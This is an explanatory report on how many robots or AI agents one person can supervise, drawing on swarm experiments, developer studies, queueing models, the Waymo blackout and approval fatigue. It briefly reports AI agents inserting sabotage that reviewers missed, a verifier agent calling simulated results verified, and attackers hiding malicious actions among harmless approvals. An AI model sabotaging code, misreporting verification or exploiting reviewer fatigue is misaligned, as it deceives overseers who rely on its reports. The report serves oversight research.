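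In their main experiments, Olsen and Wood had people use 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. Some robots stopped at the first obstacle, some bounced off and kept trying, and some planned a route around whatever they could sense nearby. All three kinds had the same controls. Some early participants took their payment without seriously trying, so the researchers switched to races in which eight people competed for cash prizes. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

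With many obstacles, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving and 5.1 of the planners. With fewer obstacles, the figure for planners rose to 9.1. In another race, the simplest robots moved faster and hit obstacles sooner, and fan-out dropped to 0.89, meaning that people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. Fan-out also fell when a smaller screen forced people to scroll. The measured span therefore varied tenfold with the robot, its speed and the difficulty of the maze, although the basic task stayed the same.

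Olsen and Wood described a plateau after which each extra robot adds less and less. They considered it too expensive to measure, and supposed only for illustration that it might lie between 4 and 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) overstates this finding by crediting them with a plateau at about eight robots.

*Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008) provides better evidence for eight, using a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Performance improved when operators went from four robots to eight, but got worse from eight to twelve. Workload rose throughout, and each robot achieved less as the team grew. According to the paper, this is consistent with earlier work that put the limit for direct human control, in which the person attends to each robot separately, at 8 to 12 robots.

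Becker and colleagues put a game online in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots to push objects through a maze or build small structures. The robots could not work unattended, so their neglect time was roughly zero and the fan-out formula would give a limit of one robot per person. But every robot obeyed the same command, so steering 500 took no more commands than steering one. Players were also faster when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot. Early testers had found it overwhelming to track 100 robots individually.

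### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known test of a very wide span of control was a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, to see whether one person could direct a swarm of real drones and ground robots in a town. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

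The robots searched the town for printed tags that represented clues, hostile fighters, explosives and a target to capture. The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase when conditions looked right. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software would choose suitable robots nearby. The robots found their own routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander's role to that of a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

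Some of the hundred robots were simulated. On the day DARPA's guests came to watch, for example, the team had 91 real vehicles and later added 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the guests left. Taranta and colleagues report that a second team in the exercise, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, had one user control 174 vehicles.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted 60 or more on a scale of 100 as overload. Across 12 shifts, about 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. Eight shifts had some overload, and the longest continuous spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Overload was much more common under pressure, making up 16% of the estimates during the 35 minutes when the guests were watching.

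These measurements are fairly rough. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from averages in a model of a different task, even though commanding a swarm is mostly visual. The noise meter broke down on every shift. The only two commanders had both helped develop the system and spent four years on the project, so a newly trained operator might do considerably worse.

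The swarm's sole commander also had a lot of help. Colleagues stood in the field as safety spotters and changed drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Others looked after the software that passed on the commander's orders, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived "neutralised" drones. The researcher running the experiment relayed radio messages. One team member even chose which plans and tactics the commander should issue.

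The number of robots was a poor guide to the commanders' workload. Average workload was highest in a session with only 26 simulated vehicles, run from a hotel conference room, though this figure is less certain because the team had no speech data that day. The longest overload came while the communications network was failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. Both commanders said that selecting individual robots added to their workload. One said that when they couldn't rely on the software to do it, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything else. On one shift, a commander had to pick out the simulated drones from a mix of real and simulated ones, knowing that a mistake might endanger colleagues on the ground.

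Wide spans also exist outside experiments. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or one for every 43. The cars drive themselves and the assistants give advice, so each car has a long neglect time, which allows the wide span. The fleet also includes parked cars, so it's hard to know how far this ratio generalises. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that driverless car companies disclose little about remote assistance and that their safety practices vary significantly.

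### When the number of subordinates changes

Most experiments fix the number of robots in advance, but an orchestrator can create new subagents during an incident. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and people then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

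When the swarm grew slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a workload equal to or lower than that of people who had already been watching the larger number. When it shrank slightly, their reported workload tended to stay above the normal level for the smaller number. Both effects faded when the number changed by eight or more. Changes that large affected accuracy instead, which fell after increases and improved after decreases.

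The effects were modest, and the researchers note that software could do most of this kind of monitoring. Still, if the findings apply to AI agents, a commander struggling with 24 agents may get less relief from stopping two than the lower number would suggest. Adding agents a few at a time also seems safer than letting an orchestrator start 20 at once.

### What each extra layer costs

FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* advises a supervisor with too many subordinates to appoint intermediate supervisors or move some of the subordinates elsewhere. Appointing supervisors adds a layer. Suppose 60 agents do the work, not counting supervisors. At a span of 5, they need 12 supervisors, who need 3 more above them, who need 1 at the top. At a span of 20, they need only 3 supervisors and 1 at the top.

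| | Span of 5 | Span of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors in each layer, from the bottom up | 12, 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Total supervisors | 16 | 4 |
| Time for a request to get a decision from the top, if each supervisor takes 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time each agent must be able to work alone, if it needs 6 minutes of attention per cycle | 24 minutes | 114 minutes |

The payments company has six people, ten fewer than a span of 5 requires. It can hire ten more, which is unrealistic during an outage, or give the lower posts to orchestrators, as it does in its chart. Each layer also adds delay and loses detail. If a supervisor who passes on a warning keeps the crucial detail 90% of the time, the detail survives two such steps 81% of the time. A span of 20 avoids most of these problems, but only if the agents can work alone for almost two hours.

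*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models this trade-off mathematically, treating the cost of a hierarchy as its wages plus the cost of slow decisions. The cheapest hierarchy generally has wider spans towards the bottom, which fits Hamilton's advice. As speed becomes more important relative to wages, the best spans at different levels become more alike. They are equal if wages don't matter at all, which is nearly the case during an outage that stops every payment.

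Adding a supervisor at the same level also has drawbacks. On the last shift at Fort Campbell, the two commanders split their part of the town into east and west and ran the swarm together. The commander in the west found the work easier, and the sensors recorded no overload. The commander in the east, whose workload the team didn't measure, found it harder because the two had to talk more and it wasn't always clear which of them had caused something near the boundary.

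### The features that set the limit

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee, and that this number depends on the goal, the field, and how much reliability matters compared with cost. There is probably no single number. A person can supervise more agents if each can safely work alone for longer, if the person can quickly catch up on what an agent has done, if the agents' work doesn't conflict, and if one instruction can direct many of them.

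One person can supervise fewer subordinates when a mistake does serious harm before anyone can step in. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on people who supervise machines remotely and reports that the time available to intervene is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience.

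By these standards, dividing the payments company's agents equally among the five colleagues is a mistake. The dozen agents that can change the live system need close attention, and their changes may conflict. The database, network and security specialists could take four each, which is about the fan-out for agents that run for 20 minutes and need 6 minutes of attention. Perhaps eight agents are drafting replies to shops, and the communications lead can handle those.

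That leaves the operations lead with 40 agents reading logs and running tests. If each one works for an hour and its result takes a minute and a half to check, fan-out is 61.5 / 1.5, or 41, so the lead could supervise them all. This would work until one of the log readers found something that changed what the database agents should be doing. Their work would no longer be separate, and the operations lead would have to spend far more than a minute and a half on the finding while 39 other agents carried on.

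## How well do people supervise several AI agents at once?

The plan for the payments company leaves the operations lead with 40 agents, assuming that each result takes a minute and a half to check. That is probably far too optimistic. In the few studies that use AI agents rather than robots, people typically keep about three running at once, and good software helps them run about one more. Even when people supervise a single agent and have nothing else to do, they often miss mistakes, and they feel almost as confident when they miss a mistake as when they catch one.

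### What developers do with several agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several programming agents in parallel. Half were PhD interns, and the rest were engineers, senior researchers and managers. On average, they did 45% of their coding with several agents at once, 49% with one agent, and 6% without AI.

Eight of the 14 people usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. No one had run more than eight at once, except for one person who assigned small, separate fixes to 20 agents in the cloud. That exception fits the robot experiments, in which people could supervise far more robots when their work didn't overlap.

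People mostly started a second agent because they were bored of waiting for the first, but the waiting time soon disappeared. One developer running five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. Eleven divided the work so that no two agents would touch the same part. One had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after another. Seven kept written notes of decisions and results, and ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. They still regularly discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. People most often missed questions and errors, which needed the fastest response.

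In an emergency, the planning section would do much of this work. The developers had to do it themselves while also answering the agents.

### A tool that keeps track of the agents

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to take over some of the bookkeeping. It reads a list of tasks and proposes which ones can run at the same time. Tasks that change the same file run one after another, and a task that needs another's output waits for it. While the agents work, the tool records what each one does at three levels of detail, from the full log to a one-line summary. A dashboard shows a card for each task, which blinks yellow if the agent stalls, hits an error or asks a question, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer still has to go to the agent's own window to answer it or inspect its work.

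In August 2026, 16 of the company's developers tried ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (written requests for a change) on one small app with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes to complete six tickets on another app with only an ordinary programming assistant. The researchers varied which tool came first and which app it was used on. Almost all the developers were fairly new to running agents in parallel.

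| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking every agent (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

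The first five differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. Tickets per minute rose by 63%, but participants didn't have to review any code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket had led to a change, but not whether people had verified that the change was right. So the 63% measures how quickly people got agents to produce code, which is only part of supervising them.

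In other ways the study may understate the benefit. Fourteen people finished all six tickets with the tool and had nothing left to do. Six of the eight who used it first said they carried planning habits from it into the session without it.

It's hard to know which part of the tool helped. People whose ratings of coordination improved most also tended to have the largest gains in tickets completed. Those whose ratings of monitoring improved most felt more efficient, but the study found no significant link between those ratings and tickets completed. With only 16 people in the study, this evidence is weak. If the pattern holds up, the payments company would gain more from separating the agents' work at the start than from a better dashboard.

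Both averages for control rose slightly, and a study this small can't rule out a modest improvement. But the same people reported being much better at noticing when an agent needed them, while feeling little better at doing something about it. When Long and colleagues asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup.

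Some of the bookkeeping seems to have been useful after all. Two developers said that checking the sessions by hand reminded them what each agent was doing. Another described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". One participant said that engineers who become managers have much the same experience, and are then less able to step in when something goes wrong.

### Why tracking is easier than checking

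Tracking an agent means knowing whether it is working, stuck, waiting or finished. Software can usually work this out from the log, almost as easily for 60 agents as for one. Checking means deciding whether the agent did the right thing. For every result, someone has to think of what could have gone wrong, look for it, and understand what they find. If a card at the payments company turns green after an agent restarts a database, the operations lead knows only that the agent has reported a restart, not whether the last few payments survived.

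Even the reported status of a run can be wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of them, a content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A simple dashboard could easily have shown those runs as finished.

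*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how people check the work of one agent at a time. The study gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, passing the tests but breaking one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

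People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. Laziness alone doesn't explain the misses, because people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases. But often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. They examined a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30.

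One task shows how specific a useful check has to be. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should have been zero. A test of a cancelled charge was sensible but couldn't reveal it.

People's confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed one. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed a defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing how their first three solutions had turned out did little to change this. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. A commander deciding whether to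 rely on a colleague's approval should therefore ask what they tested and give little weight to how sure they are.

Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a reason for the payments company to have its database specialist check the database agents, even if a colleague is better at running agents in general.

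People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect, and both figures include the time spent instructing the agent. Still, 10.8 minutes is a more realistic guess than a minute and a half for how long careful supervision takes. If each of the operations lead's agents works alone for an hour and then needs 10.8 minutes of supervision, fan-out falls from 41 to between six and seven.

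The 39% doesn't transfer to other settings, because detection depended heavily on the defect. People fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in the hardest task. The experiment may also have made them unusually suspicious. After seeing their first-round results, one participant concluded there might be a trap in the questions, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. At work, people rarely get such prompt feedback. But another participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

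A visible failure may sharpen people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, an alarm from one agent will make the operations lead more careful with the next result but may have little effect on the one after that.

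Deliberate sabotage seems even harder to catch. In *Coding with "Enemy"* (2026), cited by Long and colleagues, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a programming agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### The shortcuts people take

Developers know they can't check everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched an agent while it was working, probably because they had given it a small task it would soon finish.

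Many of the developers used shortcuts when they reviewed the work. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although code with a silent defect can pass its tests. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. They also tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

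Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if their results agreed. This is a weaker check than asking two people, because AI models tend to make the same errors.

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably don't treat these shortcuts as laziness. Reading everything would often take longer than doing the work by hand, and a rough check makes sense for a prototype that nobody will rely on. One participant who worked on a larger system did read and approve every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing how the code worked. But people can't tell from how a shortcut feels whether it is good enough for the task.

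The interviews also suggest why ParallelPilot did little to help people redirect agents. With a dashboard, people can see sooner that an agent needs help, but the agent is no easier to steer. One developer had found that giving the right information to an agent that had gone off course didn't correct it. They had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

These interviews are more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. Better agents should need less correction, but they may also get less scrutiny, judging by the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment. One of them said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

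### How much of an agent's record should people see?

Someone supervising several agents can't read the full record of their work. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which a single programming agent wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, six to nine times as fast as the average adult reads (about 5.3 tokens a second).

The gap is smaller over a whole task, because agents spend some of their time waiting for tests and other tools. Long and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words for a typical task. Reading that many words at average speed takes 13 minutes, not counting the time the supervisor needs to think about them.

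So people need some kind of summary, and a good one is hard to design. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could look at the agent's full log, its own summaries and its screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent did not find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

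The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, together with the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks, and people took longest with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows clearly that the process was reasonable, but it can hide the one step that the agent carried out badly.

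For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to its evidence. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. All these estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the difference in misplaced confidence only just excludes no effect.

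The green ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. A real product could well do the same, since software that fills in a checklist automatically would probably rely on that record too. A supervisor then sees the agent's claim twice and may mistake the tick for confirmation.

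The list of assumptions looks more promising, since several participants praised it and some used it to find errors. For the aquarium task, the list could include the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents get a different price. Only two people in the first study had spotted this assumption. At the payments company, a line such as "assumes that last night's backup is complete" would take the database specialist a few seconds to read and might save a day's payments.

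A display could also flag contradictions. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. Seeing that remark would have told a supervisor more than any summary of the process.

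Those runs had no human supervisors, and Wang and colleagues looked only at failures. Successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, in which case a display that showed all of them would overwhelm the operations lead with false alarms.

### Nobody has varied the number of agents and counted the mistakes

The studies of AI agents don't measure how well people check results as the number of agents changes, which matters most for deciding how many agents to give one person. ParallelPilot let people choose how many agents to run, but it didn't test how well they checked the results. Dissanayake and colleagues tested checking with only one agent. The browser study had people run three tasks at once, but didn't compare them with people running one. Researchers made this kind of comparison with robots years ago, by varying how many each operator supervised.

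An experiment to test this with AI agents would be fairly simple. The same people would supervise one, three, six and twelve agents for the same length of time, with a known number of silent defects hidden in the results. Researchers would measure how many defects people caught and how much work got done at each level. The share of defects caught would very likely fall as the number of agents rose, but nobody knows how quickly, or whether a tool like ParallelPilot slows the fall or merely encourages people to take on more agents.

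The samples are also small and rather similar. Most participants were programmers or worked for technology companies, and many worked for Microsoft, whose researchers were involved in three of the studies. The experimental tasks took minutes, and nobody's money was at risk. A commander in an outage has to supervise agents for hours, under pressure, while the system changes.

The payments company can test this itself without waiting for better research. In its next drill, it could plant a plausible but wrong finding in the reports of the operations lead's 40 agents and see whether the lead notices. Then it could repeat the drill with ten agents and a different wrong finding.

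## When should an agent stop and ask, and what happens when many ask at once?

An agent should stop and ask when the expected loss from acting wrongly is greater than the loss from asking. The first is the chance that the action is wrong multiplied by the damage it would then do, and the second is the person's attention plus any harm from the delay. This rule is fairly easy for one agent to follow but harder for 60, because each question delays the answers to the others and probably leaves the person a little less careful.

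### The threshold for asking

Suppose an agent at the payments company believes that restarting a database will end an outage that is costing $500 a minute. A person takes three minutes to respond, so asking costs $1,500, plus a little for the person's time. If the agent is wrong, the restart will wipe out the last few payments and cost $50,000. The agent should therefore ask if it sees more than a 3% chance of being wrong, because 3% of $50,000 is $1,500.

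The threshold depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. If the agent first copies the payments somewhere safe, a bad restart might cost only $2,000 to fix. The threshold then rises to 75%, and the agent should normally go ahead. Uncertainty about the damage lowers the threshold. If a bad restart also has a one in ten chance of destroying records worth $1 million, the expected damage from a mistake is $150,000, and the threshold falls to 1%.

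Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied this kind of weighting to 125 actions by programming agents, many of the actions deliberately hard to judge. Letting through an action that should have been blocked counted as 50 times worse than asking a needless question, which implies asking about any action with more than a 2% risk. An AI model scored the risk of each action, and the policy with the lowest total penalty referred almost all of them to a person. But Turan chose the figure of 50, and a less extreme one would have given a different answer. A company also has to choose, preferably before an outage, what figure to use for its own agents.

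Asking helps only if the person spots the mistake. If they would catch half of the bad restarts, asking prevents half of the expected loss, and the original 3% threshold doubles to 6%.

### Do agents know when to ask?

To apply the rule, an agent needs a reasonable idea of how likely it is to be wrong, and its accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has one. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The researchers then worked out how many of the least confident answers a person would have to review to bring overall reliability up to a target.

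Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the same 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher score about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% for guessing.

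The review figures are less precise than they look. Chatrath and colleagues didn't test any reviewers and assumed they would be right 90% of the time. The results also depended on how finely each system graded its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no cut-off worked for it short of reviewing everything.

Anthropic found that, in everyday use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stops to ask more often than its users interrupt it, which they do in 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience. Within Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 as the agent improved.

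| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
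| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Claude sorted these reasons itself, so the shares are approximate. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The most common reason people interrupted, in about a third of cases, was to supply something the agent could have asked for, which suggests that it often doesn't stop when it should. In 14 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent did express uncertainty, but nobody acted on it.

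### Sixty agents and one person to answer them

In a fairly calm hour, the payments company's 60 agents send 40 requests to one person, who can answer 60. It might seem that nobody would have to wait, but requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats such requests as a queue and uses a standard formula for the wait. With one person answering, the average wait is

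(requests per hour / answers per hour) / (answers per hour − requests per hour).

The average wait here is (40 / 60) / (60 − 40), or one thirtieth of an hour, which is 2 minutes. Answering takes another minute on average, which gives the 3 minutes in the database example. The formula assumes that answer times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long.

The wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly as the person runs out of spare time.

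| Requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 5 minutes |
| 55 | 11 minutes |
| 59 | 59 minutes |

This makes small differences in how often models need review important. Suppose the agents make 150 decisions an hour and need review at the same rates as the two models in the medical study. At 29.6%, they send about 44 requests an hour and wait just under 3 minutes, while at 39.2% they send about 59 and wait about 49 minutes.

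Suppose a shared fault doubles the requests to 80 an hour. The person can still answer only 60, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour and the average wait keeps growing with it. After an hour, a new request has about 20 others ahead of it and takes 21 minutes to get an answer. If the company then fixes the fault and requests drop back to 40 an hour, the backlog takes another hour to clear.

These figures assume that agents carry on with other work while they wait. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, it sends no new requests in the meantime. The queue then levels off when about 15 agents, a quarter of the company's total, are idle, since the other 45 send 60 requests an hour.

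The same average workload can also produce very different waits. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of organisations in which people check AI-generated work, shows that waiting depends partly on how much review times vary. If 95% of the 40 requests take half a minute each and the rest take ten and a half minutes each, the average review still takes one minute, but the average wait rises from 2 minutes to almost 6. The wait grows because one difficult question, such as one about a database, can hold up many trivial ones.

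A backlog also raises the threshold for asking. When the database agent faces a 21-minute delay, asking costs $10,500, so by the basic rule it should ask only if it sees more than a 21% chance that restarting the database is wrong. Wang and Rachev (2026) prove a general version of this in *Operating Imperfect AI*. In their model, the best threshold rises as the queue gets longer, because each new question delays those behind it, and falls as the AI becomes less reliable. A shared fault lengthens the queue and makes the AI less reliable at the same time, so people are hardest to reach when the agents most need them. Beyond a certain load, any threshold low enough to keep the work safe makes the queue grow endlessly.

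The proof assumes that a manager knows how much harm errors and delay would cause and how reliable the AI currently is. An outage commander will rarely know either. It's still useful to know that a fixed threshold is likely to be wrong in a crisis, and that adjusting it can't make up for having far too few people.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

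More than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and police, fire or other emergency crews removed at least two themselves. At least three of the taxis also got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

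The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond. Like the overloaded duty officer at Manchester Arena, Waymo's staff were hardest to reach when other services most needed them. The company eventually suspended service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

When every car meets the same fault, their requests arrive close together rather than at random. If 1,500 cars each asked one question at once, and 70 assistants took a minute over each answer, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The same assistants might easily handle far more questions spread over a day.

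The legal scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some taxis were also blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have caused much longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone would. Waymo has not published enough to settle this.

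Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 and said it was giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. The company would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

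Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published a ratio of about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles. The assistants answer requests as they come in, and a car can reject their advice. Because they don't continuously monitor any particular group of cars, the ratio is not really a span of control. It is more like the number of telephone operators per customer, from which you can infer little about the wait unless you also know how often customers call. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven driverless car companies it asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

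### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in how carefully someone reviews requests after approving many of them. From the outside it can look like efficiency, because reading less carefully can help a person shorten the queue.

In the most direct test of whether people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

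The testers weren't working on their own code, so they probably had less reason to be careful than a commander with a live payment system. Because each person saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures describe different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. But even among testers who saw the command early, more than four in five missed it, which fatigue can't fully explain. They may have learned from previous work that almost every request is harmless.

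Records of real work support this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Code typically waited 3.9 hours for a review at first and 13.5 hours later on, perhaps because reviewers had more to review.

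The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had probably not become more lenient about everything.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), programmers said they clicked through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't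 make clear what the action would do.

If human reviewers tire, referring every action to them can be less safe than referring only some. Turan simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then became steadily less reliable. When the system referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. But Turan assumed the rate of fatigue, and nobody has yet measured it in real people well enough to say how often agents should ask.

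### Fewer and better requests

Reducing the number of requests would shorten the queue and ease the fatigue, so it is probably the best place to start. Suppose each of the 60 agents takes 100 actions an hour. A person who approved every action would handle 6,000 requests an hour. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. At that rate, asking only about irreversible actions would produce 48 requests an hour, with an average wait of 4 minutes. The irreversible share would probably be higher during an outage, when more of the work changes live systems.

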